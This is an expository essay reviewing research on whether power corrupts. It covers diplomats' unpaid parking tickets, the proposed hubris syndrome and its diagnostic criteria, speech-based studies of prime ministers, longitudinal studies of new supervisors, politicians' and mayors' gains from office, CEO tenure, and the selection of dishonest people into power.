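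James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop delivered envelopes to rich and poor households in a Dutch city as if by mistake, without telling the residents that they were in an experiment. Residents could see that some envelopes held cash and others held a payment that only the intended recipient could use. Rich households passed on more of the envelopes than poor households did.

This does not prove that the rich were kinder. A twenty-euro note is worth more to a family that has run out of money before payday, and people under financial strain may also forget to post a letter. Once the researchers allowed for these pressures, they found no difference in how much rich and poor households cared about the stranger, and concluded that the main difference between the two groups was that the rich had more money.

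A powerful person who already has everything she wants has less to gain from petty theft, so a large advantage might reduce some kinds of dishonesty without changing her concern for others. It would do much less to prevent abuses that bring things money cannot buy, such as obedience or revenge.

### Diplomats who did not have to pay

Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied diplomats at the United Nations in New York, who had wealth and status and could not easily be punished. The police could ticket their cars, but until late 2002 diplomatic immunity kept the city from making them pay. The diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in about five years.

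Immunity gives diplomats freedom from punishment, which often comes with power, without giving them control over anyone else, so it is not power in the sense used so far. Diplomats from every country parked in the same streets under the same immunity, so differences in how they parked could reflect their home countries' norms.

Those norms mattered a great deal. Diplomats from countries that surveys rated as more corrupt left many more tickets unpaid. Some missions had dozens or hundreds of unpaid tickets per diplomat each year, while others, including those of Norway and Sweden, had none. Even with immunity, many diplomats obeyed the parking rules in a city where parking is notoriously difficult.

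Home culture may not be the only reason some diplomats parked illegally more than others. A corrupt government may choose different sorts of people as diplomats, which would be a selection effect, and a strict foreign ministry may insist that its staff pay their fines. Illegal parking is also a small offence, and someone who does it often might still refuse a bribe. But the pattern fits an opportunity effect well, because people with different habits and values used the same freedom differently.

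In 2002 New York City gained the right to take away diplomatic number plates from cars with more than three unpaid tickets. Diplomats' unpaid violations then fell by almost 98%, far too quickly for their values to have changed. Enforcement changed their behavior, but the drop doesn't tell us about their character, since even a corrupt person will park legally to keep the plates.

A power holder nobody could punish would be in roughly the same position as the diplomats before 2002. That person's behavior would depend heavily on the norms they already held and on how long those norms lasted without enforcement. But even the diplomats had some outside restraint, because their own governments could recall them.

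## What is hubris syndrome, and is it a disorder?

Hubris syndrome is a proposed personality change that appears after a person gains substantial power and tends to fade after they lose it. Heads of government have great power, and some hold it for a decade. David Owen, who trained as a doctor and was Britain's foreign secretary in the late 1970s, came to believe that this experience changes some leaders' personalities. He and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson described the syndrome in the journal Brain in 2009, naming it after the ancient Greek word for the arrogance that leads powerful people to disaster.

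According to Jarrett (2009), in *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?*, Owen and Davidson thought the most dangerous conditions were overwhelming success, years in power and few constraints. Owen (2008) had already argued in *Hubris syndrome* that the risk grows with the amount of power a person has and how long they hold it. He thought people were less at risk if they stayed modest, open to criticism and able to keep a sense of humour. If he is right, power changes some leaders over years, too slowly for any laboratory experiment to detect.

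### The fourteen criteria

Owen and Davidson proposed 14 behaviours as criteria. *Psychiatry and politicians* (Russell, 2011), an assessment by a psychiatrist who had not helped develop the idea, lists them all. The behaviours fall roughly into five themes, and an asterisk marks the five that Owen and Davidson considered unique to the syndrome.

| Theme | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Glory and image | Sees the world as a place to win glory through power; acts mainly to improve their own image; cares too much about image and presentation |
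| Mission | Speaks with messianic zeal; treats themselves and the nation or organisation as one*; uses the royal "we"* |
| Superiority | Has excessive self-confidence; shows contempt for others |
| A higher court | Feels answerable only to history or God; is certain that this court will vindicate them* |
| Judgement | Loses contact with reality; is restless and impulsive*; lets moral certainty override practicality, cost and outcome*; is incompetent because they neglect the details of policy |

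A diagnosis requires at least three of the 14 symptoms, including at least one of the five unique ones. Owen and Davidson called those five unique because they did not find them among the criteria for personality disorders in DSM-IV, the edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual then in use. Seven of the other nine overlap with narcissistic personality disorder, a lasting pattern of grandiosity, hunger for admiration and lack of empathy. One of the remaining two overlaps with antisocial personality disorder, which involves disregard for other people's rights, and the other with histrionic personality disorder, which involves exaggerated emotion and attention-seeking.

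At least one of the "unique" behaviours is not really unique, since DSM-IV did list impulsivity among the signs of antisocial personality disorder.

The threshold is also low. The number of different sets of three behaviours that are enough for a diagnosis is

(all sets of three from 14) − (sets of three from the nine that are not unique) = 364 − 84 = 280

Two leaders could therefore both have hubris syndrome without sharing a single sign. By contrast, any two people diagnosed with narcissistic personality disorder under DSM-IV had at least one sign in common, because the diagnosis required five out of nine.

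The diagnosis applies only to people who had held substantial power for some time before the behaviours appeared and who have no history of major depressive illness. The second rule is intended to separate the syndrome from bipolar disorder. In an interview with The Psychologist, Owen limited the syndrome to people with no mental illness whose personalities could previously have been called normal.

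### Why the timing matters

Personality disorders usually begin by early adulthood. A politician who was grandiose at 20 and is still grandiose as prime minister hasn't changed. His rise would be a selection effect, in which grandiose people are more likely to gain power. Showing that power changed a politician requires evidence of what he was like before he had it.

David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister from 1916 to 1922, is a good example of the proposed sequence. Russell describes him as a wartime leader who dominated his cabinet through talent and personality but valued conciliation. After the victory of 1918, the public acclaimed him as the man who had won the war. By 1921 and 1922, people around him found him arrogant. He interfered in the work of senior ministers and developed a taste for international conferences before he fell from power.

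If the symptoms fade after a leader loses power, that helps to rule out some other causes. Early dementia might also cause contempt and poor judgement late in a career, but it does not improve when a leader loses an election. Exhaustion and stress might improve, so they are harder to rule out. Richard Nixon's mental state deteriorated during his last 18 months as president, as the threat of impeachment grew, and his health was improving within months of his resignation in August 1974. The improvement may have come from losing power, from the end of the threat, or from both.

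The behaviours would also seem to fade if leaving office only removed the opportunity for them. A former prime minister cannot launch a reckless invasion, overrule the cabinet or say "we" on behalf of a government. He might be as contemptuous as ever, but with fewer people there to record it. Comparing how he treated his driver before, during and after his time in office would give better evidence of whether he had recovered.

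### A century of leaders

Owen and Davidson applied their criteria to the US presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years. They judged that one president, George W. Bush, definitely had the syndrome, as did four prime ministers: Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair. Owen's 2008 article had named all of them except Chamberlain. Owen and Davidson thought Clement Attlee, Harold Macmillan and John Major had governed without developing the syndrome. They left open the case of Gordon Brown, who was then in office, but saw early signs in his claim to have ended boom and bust.

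Other illnesses complicate several cases. Lyndon Johnson had repeated episodes of depression, and a 2006 review of presidential biographies concluded that he had shown features of bipolar disorder in office. The rule about depression would exclude him however hubristic his conduct. Russell sees strong evidence of the syndrome in Nixon, especially after his re-election in 1972, but also describes his anxiety, depression and misuse of alcohol. Anthony Eden, who took Britain into the Suez crisis of 1956, had recurrent fevers after a failed operation and was taking a drug that combined an amphetamine with a barbiturate. These exclusions make the remaining cases easier to interpret, but a count of cases will miss anyone who was both ill and changed by power.

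Blair's case shows how much the diagnosis depends on who makes it. The criteria about glory and image require a judgement about motive. Blair's governments cared a great deal about presentation, but a leader may do so either to win applause or to win votes.

Owen and Davidson counted his hyperbolic speeches as a clear sign of his sense of mission. It is harder to show that he treated himself and the nation as one or used the royal "we", because speaking for the country is part of a prime minister's job.

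The criteria about superiority are also hard to apply. Blair needed confidence to go to war in Iraq in 2003 despite very large protests, but whether that confidence was excessive depends partly on one's view of the war. A leader can also overrule protesters without despising them.

Owen and Davidson also cited Blair's remark about how his decision on Iraq would be judged: "If you believe in God, it's made by God as well." But Blair had just said that other people would judge it, so the remark doesn't show that he felt answerable only to God. It also doesn't show that he was certain of God's approval, since a believer may well fear God's judgment.

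The criteria about judgement fit best. Owen criticised Bush and Blair for going to war, apparently without planning properly for what would follow. This could count both as moral certainty overriding practicality and as neglect of detail. Owen and Davidson saw Blair's constant travel as a sign of the syndrome, presumably of restlessness, though a prime minister has many reasons to travel. Blair was wrong about Iraq's weapons, but intelligence agencies were wrong too, so the mistake alone doesn't mean he had lost contact with reality.

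A generous reader could therefore find five behaviours: exalted speech, answering to a higher court, restlessness, moral certainty and neglect of detail. But a strict reader might accept only the two that concern planning for Iraq, which is one fewer than a diagnosis requires. Russell declined to discuss Bush and Blair because the events were too recent. Owen acknowledged this difficulty, although he had also had personal contact with Blair between 1998 and 2003.

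### Can speech reveal the change?

Researchers can count the words in dated speeches without having to decide whether a leader is arrogant. In *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues (2014) reasoned that four of the syndrome's 14 symptoms should affect a person's choice of words. They compared the speeches of Thatcher and Blair, whom Owen and Davidson had diagnosed with the syndrome, with those of Major, who had not been given that diagnosis.

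One of their measures was Shannon entropy, which describes how unpredictable a series of choices is:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the time that a speaker makes each choice, and the sum covers all the choices. If a speaker uses "we" and "I" equally often, the entropy of that choice is 1. If she uses "we" nine times out of ten, her choice is easier to predict and the entropy falls to about 0.47. An impulsive leader might speak less predictably, which would raise the entropy. The researchers also looked for words that became more or less common with time in office, and for words unusually common in particular periods.

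According to Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013), changes in Thatcher's and Blair's language seemed to follow the course of their hubristic behaviour. Throughout their time in office, both also used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major ever did in his.

The word "throughout" is a problem for the theory, because if Thatcher and Blair already said "we" more than Major when they took office, at least part of the difference did not come from years of power. It may reflect personality, party or style of government. The study also compared them with only one leader, and Owen was one of its four authors. At most, it shows that leaders Owen had called hubristic spoke differently from one he had not.

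Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, tested the pronoun finding in a very different language. They analysed 454 short replies and remarks in parliamentary debate by the four prime ministers who governed Hungary between 1998 and 2018. They chose these because speechwriters were unlikely to have prepared them. Hungarian speakers often leave out the pronoun and show the person through the verb ending, so the researchers counted verb endings as well as pronouns. The table gives the share of first-person forms that were plural ("we" rather than "I"), with the number of forms in brackets.

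| Prime minister and term | Pronouns | Verb endings |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42% (57) | 32% (379) |
| Péter Medgyessy, 2002–2004 | 31% (58) | 32% (436) |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 23% (26) | 30% (210) |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 54% (84) | 45% (317) |
| Gordon Bajnai, 2009–2010 | 38% (42) | 36% (228) |
| Viktor Orbán, 2010–2014 | 57% (203) | 46% (875) |
| Viktor Orbán, 2014–2018 | 54% (229) | 40% (954) |

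Orbán and Gyurcsány both used "we" more in their second terms than in their first. This is better evidence of change than the British comparison because it compares each man with himself. Orbán's second term also began with a two-thirds majority in parliament, which allowed him to remove many constraints on his power. Magyari and colleagues conclude that re-election or long periods in office may increase hubristic tendencies.

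But Orbán's use of "we" did not rise again in his third term, and the share for verb endings may even have fallen slightly. The researchers suggest that the effect had peaked. That is possible, but the same figures would also fit a change of political style in 2010 unrelated to hubris. Orbán had also spent the eight years before his second term in opposition, so he did not accumulate power steadily. Gyurcsány's first-term figure for pronouns rests on only 26 words, about six of them plural.

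The meaning of "we" is uncertain too. A leader who says "We must cut spending" may identify himself with the nation, or may want to share the blame. Magyari and colleagues acknowledge that people of high status generally use "we" more, perhaps because they are thinking about the group. But they cite earlier studies, including one of chief executives, which found that its use distinguishes hubristic leaders from others of similar rank. This answers the objection only if the original judgements about who was hubristic were sound.

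The two studies cover seven prime ministers. A stronger test would compare leaders' spontaneous speech before, during and after office, and ask readers who did not know the speaker or date to decide what each "we" meant.

### Is it a disorder?

A psychiatrist normally interviews the patient before making a diagnosis. Owen and Davidson worked from biographies and other public records, and they warned against spreading labels prematurely. *Mental incapacity in high office* (Smith, Bhugra and colleagues, 2025) describes controversial speculation about the mental health of recent American presidents and other leaders. Public records remain weaker evidence than an interview, even if interviews are hard to get. Defenders of diagnosis at a distance can argue that a leader with the syndrome would have little insight into it and would be unlikely to agree to an interview.

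Biographers and their readers also know how events turned out. Freedman (2011), in *Mental states and political decisions*, points out that Thatcher took an enormous gamble when she went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. It succeeded, but if it had failed, people would still be arguing about her recklessness. Russell suggests replacing the list of behaviours with a judgement, kept separate from the politics, about whether a leader is making unwise and risky decisions that harm the people they represent. He admits that only people close to the decisions are likely to notice a change. His version would reduce the influence of political disagreement, but it could increase hindsight bias because raters would have to consider harm. Researchers could reduce this bias by giving raters only documents written before the outcome of each decision.

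Freedman also wonders how anyone can decide when self-confidence becomes "excessive" or concern for image "disproportionate". In overconfidence experiments, researchers can compare people's predictions with the right answers, but a prime minister's decision to go to war rarely has a right answer that everyone accepts. Freedman accepts that supreme power isolates leaders and surrounds them with sycophants, which encourages hubris, but he doubts whether the criteria can distinguish hubris from the confidence that leadership often requires.

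Wessely (2006), in *The psychiatry of hubris*, worries that a diagnosis of hubris could bring back insulting terms for difficult or dangerous people. Psychiatrists have largely stopped using such terms. MacSuibhne (2009) argues that leaders who get out of control are a political problem and that it is a mistake to treat this as a disease. Russell replies that Owen chose the word "syndrome", meaning a set of symptoms that tend to occur together, to avoid claiming that hubris is an illness. He adds that psychiatrists diagnose mild conditions as well as severe ones. Both sides could be right, since a recognisable change in personality might still call for political measures such as term limits rather than psychiatric treatment.

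The overlap with narcissism is a more serious problem for the claim that power corrupts. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2011), a lecture to psychiatrists in New York, Owen repeated that he and Davidson did not know exactly how the two conditions were related. Elsewhere he wrote that it "does not really matter" whether hubris syndrome is a separate diagnosis or a subtype of narcissistic personality disorder. It may not matter to a cabinet that has to restrain its leader, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know the cause, because power may only have revealed narcissism that the leader already had.

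Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes hubris syndrome. Owen compared it with post-traumatic stress disorder in The Conversation's *Hubris power and the correct way to topple dictators*, and said that recognition might take another 20 years. Russell had seen a similar delay with bulimia nervosa, which he first described in 1979 and which entered the WHO's manual in 1992. But doctors could interview and follow many people with bulimia or post-traumatic stress, and they have far fewer potential cases of hubris syndrome to study because very few people become president.

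In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five kinds of evidence for the validity of a diagnosis. Hubris syndrome does best on clinical description, since Owen and Davidson described it vividly, although several of their criteria are vague. Its laboratory evidence comes from the studies of pronouns. As for separation from other disorders, it is fairly easy to distinguish from antisocial personality disorder or mania, but distinguishing it from narcissism requires good evidence about the person's earlier life.

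Hubris syndrome is a useful description of how some leaders behave, but it is not yet an established disorder. Following leaders after they leave office would show whether they recover, but the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. It is nearly impossible to study whether the syndrome runs in families, because several members of one family seldom hold great power. There is also no good evidence that psychiatrists who assessed the same leader independently would agree on the diagnosis.

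### How common is it, and does power cause it?

Eighteen people served as prime minister from Herbert Asquith in 1908 to Gordon Brown in 2009, and eighteen as president from Theodore Roosevelt to George W. Bush. Owen and Davidson's five cases are about 14% of these 36 leaders. They include four of the 18 prime ministers (22%) and one of the 18 presidents (6%). With so few people, the difference between the two countries could easily be due to chance.

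Errors of judgement could also produce a similar total. Suppose none of the 36 had the syndrome, but a biographer had a 10% chance of mistakenly seeing each behaviour in each leader, independently of the others. The chance of a false diagnosis would be

P(at least 3 of all 14) − P(none of the 5 unique) × P(at least 3 of the other 9)

= 0.158 − (0.590 × 0.053) ≈ 0.13

or between four and five leaders out of 36. If the chance of each mistake were 20%, nearly half the leaders would qualify. Real mistakes would not be independent, and nobody has measured how often they happen, so this does not show that the five diagnoses were wrong. It does mean that the number of cases, on its own, is weak evidence that the syndrome exists.

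Biographers also have more material on long-serving leaders. Thatcher governed for eleven years and Blair for ten, while Andrew Bonar Law lasted seven months, so Thatcher and Blair had many more chances to make a grandiose remark or a reckless decision. The syndrome could therefore be linked to time in office even if leaders don't change.

Owen and Davidson thought the syndrome could affect anyone with power, not only heads of government. But they also believed the syndrome was an exaggerated form of the traits that help people gain power. If so, power might badly change people who were already unusually ambitious and self-assured, but affect others much less.

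## What do years in office do to people?

Owen believed that the danger of hubris grows the longer a leader stays in power, but five diagnoses based on biographies are too few to test that, and laboratory experiments are too short.

### Fading, staying level or building up

An effect that appears within an hour of gaining power could fade over time, as a new boss gets used to people laughing at his jokes and stops enjoying it. It could also stay the same, or grow because each year of flattery and minor abuses makes the next abuse easier. The table shows how an effect that starts at *d* = 0.2 would change over time, using invented rates of fading and growth.

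| | At the start | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Stays level | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Grows by 0.05 a year | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

In the earlier example, an effect of 0.2 raised the number of dangerously reckless people from 23 in 1,000 to 36. After ten years in power, the number would return to 23 if the effect faded, but rise to 97 if it built up.

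To tell these patterns apart, researchers would have to measure the same conduct in the same people before they gain power, soon afterwards and every few years after that, and do the same for similar people who never gain it. Suppose Daniel and a nurse on another ward treat their colleagues equally well until Daniel takes over the rota. If the effect of power fades, a gap in how they treat colleagues should open and then close while he still has the job. If the effect builds up, the gap should keep widening. Measuring Daniel after he gives up the rota would also help, since he would no longer have the opportunities it gave him.

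Comparing people who have held power for years with people who have just gained it can mislead, though it costs much less than following the same people over time. If half of 100 new managers are ruthless, and 5% of the ruthless managers and 15% of the others leave each year, about 30 ruthless managers and 10 others will remain after ten years. The ruthless share will have risen from a half to three quarters, although nobody's character has changed.

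### Employees who became supervisors

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?*, came fairly close to the ideal design. They used a national survey of Americans that began in 1995, with follow-up surveys of the same people roughly 10 and 20 years later. They selected 90 people who supervised nobody in the first survey but were supervisors in both the second and third.

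Li and colleagues matched these 90 people with 161 who never became supervisors but had similar propensity scores, which estimate a person's probability of becoming a supervisor from their age, sex, education, income and personality at the start. This reduces the selection problem but can't remove differences the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for power. The researchers then repeated the analysis with an Australian survey from 2005, 2009 and 2013, comparing 431 new supervisors with 818 other employees.

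Both surveys measured the "Big Five" personality traits. Compared with the matched employees, the new supervisors became more conscientious, meaning more organised, hard-working and dependable. The effect size was 0.37 over about 20 years in the United States and 0.12 over eight years in Australia. Both are slightly under 0.02 a year, which is consistent with a slow build-up. But the questionnaires differed, and the researchers fitted a straight line to only three measurements, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

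Becoming a supervisor had no reliable effect on the other four traits (emotional stability, extraversion, openness and agreeableness). The result for agreeableness matters most here, because people rated themselves on words such as "sympathetic", "caring" and "kind". If power steadily reduced concern for others, those ratings should have fallen.

This is some evidence against the idea that power eventually makes everyone callous, but it is limited. People described themselves, and a supervisor who no longer notices how his staff feel may still think he is kind. The American study had only 90 supervisors, so it could have missed a small decline. Most of these people also had modest power and presumably had bosses of their own.

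The rise in conscientiousness is also only partly reassuring. The surveys measured whether people were organised, efficient or hard-working, and an official who takes bribes can be all of those. The researchers included only people who were still supervisors at the third survey. Anyone who was promoted, grew careless and lost the job was left out, which could make supervisors seem to improve more than they did.

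Li and colleagues attribute the rise in conscientiousness to the demands of the job. In the Australian survey, new supervisors increasingly agreed with statements such as "I have to work very intensely in my job", and this increase statistically accounted for the rise. In their explanation, a new supervisor's staff and managers expect certain behaviour and react badly when they don't get it, until the behaviour becomes a habit. The two changes happened over the same years, so we can't tell from the data which came first. If the explanation is right, the improvement depends on other people being able to make demands, and a person who answered to nobody might not improve.

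German data suggest the opposite for conscientiousness. *Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2022) used a long-running national survey to compare 2,683 leaders with 33,663 other people. It covered the five years before and the five years after promotion, according to *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, an article from the Berlin science park Adlershof.

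Years before their promotion, future leaders were already more extraverted, open, emotionally stable and conscientious than other people, trusted others more and were more willing to take risks. As promotion approached, they became even more extraverted, open and willing to take risks, and felt more in control of their lives. After promotion they became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious, but their self-esteem rose.

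The studies may disagree about conscientiousness because their samples differ. Li and colleagues included only supervisors who stayed in the role for years, and compared them with a matched group. Germans and Australians may also mean different things by "leader". The claim that leadership makes people more conscientious needs more support.

The German finding about risk fits poorly with the approach-inhibition theory, which predicts that people will take more risks once they have power. These leaders were boldest shortly before they got it. That matches Maner's finding that people who want power become cautious after they gain it, and it suggests that ambition may cause some of the effects researchers attribute to power. The results also depend on when a study begins. A researcher who first measured these people just before promotion would conclude that leadership makes people cautious.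 Starting five years earlier might show little change, because the traits that had risen eventually returned to their starting level, according to Adlershof's *Zur Führung wird man nicht geboren*.

The rise in self-esteem lasted longer. It might be the start of the overconfidence people worry about in long-serving leaders, or just satisfaction at having done well. To find out, researchers could ask the same leaders to make predictions every year and check whether their confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

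### Politicians who narrowly won

We can learn little from surveys of supervisors about people with the power to enrich themselves. Candidates who win seats in India's state assemblies gain that power, and all candidates must publicly disclose their wealth each time they run. In *The Private Returns to Public Office*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014) used these disclosures to compare winners with runners-up.

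Election winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than those of runners-up. At 4 points, a winner who started with the same wealth as the runner-up would be about a fifth richer after a five-year term. The gap also appeared in close elections, so it probably doesn't exist just because people who are good at making money are also good at winning elections. It was larger in more corrupt states and among ministers, whose advantage Fisman and colleagues put at 13 to 29 points a year in an earlier version of the paper.

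The researchers think the winners were probably using their office to extract money. But the figures can't establish whether office changed them, since the runners-up might have done the same with a few hundred more votes. Disclosures also leave out anything a politician manages to hide, and they can show growth in wealth only for people who ran at least twice.

The financial advantage of winning was concentrated among candidates who already held the seat. Fisman and colleagues trace this to incumbents who lost, whose wealth then grew slowly. Losing office seems to have hurt them financially, but this doesn't show that politicians enriched themselves more in a second term than in a first.

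*The Private Gains from Political Office* (Bastos, 2025) made a similar comparison of Brazilian mayors and runners-up in close elections. The average mayor gained only modestly from office, but in towns with weak institutions, mayors' wealth grew 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year faster than that of runners-up. Greed caused by holding office wouldn't by itself explain why mayors gained more in these towns, though stronger institutions elsewhere may have stopped equally greedy mayors from enriching themselves. The Indian and Brazilian results therefore fit an opportunity effect at least as well as a change in character.

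Researchers in Zambia invited politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election to play games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. Holding office increased reciprocity. Winners and losers faced the same choices in the games, so differences in opportunity can't easily explain the result. The study is among the better evidence that real power changes how people behave.

It is harder to say whether they changed for the worse. An official who returns favours may repay a bribe or keep her side of a bargain with a rival party. She may simply have learnt that politics depends on favours and carried the habit into the game. The study compared people in office with people out of it, so it can't show whether reciprocity keeps growing with each term.

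### Mayors who stayed longer

Italian towns hold auctions to choose the firms that carry out public works. *Tenure in office and public procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) examines whether these auctions went worse the longer a mayor stayed in office.

Voters may keep re-electing mayors who are unusually popular, competent or well connected, so the researchers compared towns where the mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor narrowly lost.

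They also used a change in the law. In March 1993, Italy limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had begun earlier. A mayor who took office in February 1993 could therefore win two more terms, but one who took office a few months later could win only one. Towns held elections at different times, so which mayors got the extra chance was largely a matter of luck. An earlier version of *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* uses this difference to study auctions held between 2000 and 2005.

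When mayors stayed in office longer, fewer firms bid for each town contract and the work cost more. Local firms and firms that had won before were more likely to win. The higher costs make it less convincing that mayors had good reasons to favour local builders, such as knowing their work. Coviello and Gagliarducci conclude that mayors and a few favoured firms may gradually have begun to collude, and they found less support for other explanations.

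This is the best evidence so far that harm from holding office can build up over years, though the increase may have had little to do with the mayors' characters. Collusion requires trust, because either side can report the other. Builders need time to find out whether a mayor will take bribes, and the mayor needs time to learn which builders can keep quiet. Honest firms may also notice that they never win and stop bidding. A mayor who was willing to collude from his first day could therefore do more harm each year because his network was growing. In his last permitted term, he would also have no re-election to worry about.

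If some of these mayors later governed a different town, their records there would help settle the question. A mayor whose character had changed should do badly from the start, while one who had depended on his contacts should begin with fairly clean auctions that get worse over several years. The test would be imperfect, because the second mayor would already have learnt how to arrange a collusive deal.

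### The seasons of a chief executive

Donald Hambrick and Gregory Fukutomi proposed that chief executives also get worse if they stay too long, but for different reasons. In *The seasons of a CEO's tenure* (1991), they divided an executive's time in the job into five phases:

1. **Response to mandate.** The new chief executive does what the board appointed them to do.
2. **Experimentation.** They feel secure enough to try other approaches.
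3. **Selection of an enduring theme.** They settle on the approach that seems to work best.
4. **Convergence.** They make smaller changes that reinforce it.
5. **Dysfunction.** They keep to it even when it no longer works.

Roberto (2023) describes the later phases in terms that resemble the hubris criteria. Executives who have stayed too long become closed-minded and less tolerant of dissent. Successful ones start to believe their own publicity and give themselves too much credit for results that came from colleagues or a favourable market.

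The theory is mainly about judgement and openness to information, and it doesn't require an executive to become selfish or dishonest. Someone who built a chain of shops on low prices may keep cutting prices after customers have moved online, while treating her staff as well as she ever did. Evidence for the theory would therefore not show that years in power make people cruel.

The theory predicts that a company's performance will rise and then fall during a chief executive's tenure. *Performance over the CEO Lifecycle* cites three studies from 2001 to 2006 that support this prediction, and reports a strong early rise followed by a sharp decline for one group of executives. It also reports that companies with longer-serving chief executives performed better overall.

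These findings are compatible because boards tend to dismiss executives who do badly. Chief Executive's *How To Navigate Each Phase Of The CEO Journey* reports that half of all chief executives have left by the end of their sixth year, and that company performance often stagnates or declines around year five. Those who reach year 15 must have either performed well or become very hard to remove. Long-serving executives can therefore have good results on average even if most executives eventually perform worse than they once did.

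Sudden deaths avoid part of this problem because boards don't choose when they happen. Fortune (2024) reports that a company's share price tends to rise when a chief executive who has served more than 13 years dies unexpectedly. Investors apparently expect the company to do better without that person.

Investors may be wrong, and we can't tell their reasons from a share price. Perhaps the executive had stopped listening, or perhaps the executive had not changed and investors were relieved because the board had grown too weak, or too friendly, to replace someone with an outdated strategy. Fortune also warns boards against dismissing leaders just because they have served for ten years, since some who stayed far longer have done extremely well.

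One later finding complicates the claim that executives' minds close. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Graf-Vlachy, Bundy and Hambrick, in which chief executives' cognitive complexity increased with tenure. Cognitive complexity is the degree to which a person distinguishes different aspects of an issue and sees how they are connected. Hambrick was also an author of the earlier paper, so this result doesn't come from a critic of his theory. Years in power do not seem to make executives think more crudely, though they could still reject unwelcome news, perhaps by finding cleverer reasons to dismiss it.

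### Longer than a working life

Some rulers have held power for much longer than the 20 or so years that the American survey followed supervisors. Fidel Castro led Cuba for nearly half a century. Louis XIV was king of France for 72 years and governed in person for 54 of them. But nobody can compare Louis with a similar man who never became king, and because he inherited the throne at four, nobody can compare him with himself before he had power either.

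Age is another complication, because someone who has ruled for 40 years is also 40 years older and may be more tired, forgetful or set in their ways for reasons unrelated to power. Researchers can allow for this by comparing leaders with people of the same age who never held power, as Li and colleagues did. They can't do that for reigns like Louis's, because there are too few such reigns and those rulers never took personality tests.

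No study has repeatedly measured how people with great power treat others over several decades. Nobody has held power for longer than a human life, but an emulation could do so fairly soon. At 100 times human speed, it would experience Louis's 72 years in under nine months.

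## What decides whether a person with power behaves well or badly?

In the Swiss experiment on student leaders, about four in five of those who gained power abandoned a standard they had set beforehand. The rest kept to it, so the person seems to matter. Circumstances seem to matter too, since Brazilian mayors gained only modestly from office on average but much more where institutions were weak. Power may also tend to go to certain kinds of people.

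### Do selfish people rise?

In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested whether selfishness and bullying help people gain power at work. They measured the personalities of students at American universities and contacted them again about 14 years later. In the first study, 457 former students reported their influence at work, their control over subordinates and their rank. In the second, another 214 did the same, and their coworkers also rated the former students' power and described how they behaved.

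Students who were one standard deviation above average in extraversion later had about a quarter of a standard deviation more power. For disagreeableness, the tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, the corresponding figures were 0.05 and 0.02 standard deviations, and neither differed reliably from zero. Disagreeable people did no better in organisations with a combative culture.

The coworkers' ratings suggest why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which went with about 0.11 standard deviations more power, but they were also less helpful and caring, which went with about 0.16 less. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so organisations neither favoured selfish people nor kept them from power.

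Anderson and colleagues suggest that when powerful people behave badly, their power may be the cause, but their own data give this idea little support. When they also analysed personality at the end of the study, disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. If rising through an organisation had made people selfish, a link should have appeared by then, unless the questionnaires missed it. However, the participants were only about 38 on average, and the study provides little evidence about people at the very top. According to Medical Xpress (2020), Anderson also noted that the findings don't directly apply to electoral politics.

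Dominance may be a better predictor of who rises. Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, measured it with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way". In two samples of working people, those with power over others scored about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations higher on dominance than those without. This fits the first result, because dominance is partly a facet of extraversion, which did help people rise. But Kim and Guinote measured dominance and rank at the same time, so having power may have made some people more dominant.

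Dominant people were also less honest. In one study, 204 students threw a die twice in private and received a raffle ticket for each point they reported. The more dominant students reported higher scores. In another, 179 employees needed a total of 14 from five virtual throws to qualify for a well-paid task. The researchers had fixed the total at 12, so the 35% who claimed 14 or more were lying.

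Employees with power lied more often than other employees. Kim and Guinote argue that this may be a selection effect, because the link between power and lying was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for dominance. But the estimate fell only from 0.36 to 0.30. In a later survey about breaking Covid-19 rules, controlling for dominance reduced the estimate from 0.12 to 0.10. Dominance therefore explains perhaps a sixth of the association in each case.

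### Offices that attract the dishonest

Dishonest people have more reason to want offices that give them opportunities to take bribes. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, studied this in India, where government jobs can offer such opportunities. They asked 669 final-year college students to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for higher numbers. An honest student's total would average about 147 and exceed 173 only about 1% of the time. About a third of the students reported totals above 173.

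In an earlier version of the paper, Hanna and Wang report that students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. They also gave the dice task to 165 government nurses from an earlier experiment, in which Hanna and another colleague had checked attendance at random over two years. Nurses with above-average dice totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. The task is more convincing than most laboratory measures of honesty because it predicted misconduct in a real public job, which direct questions about attitudes to bribery did not.

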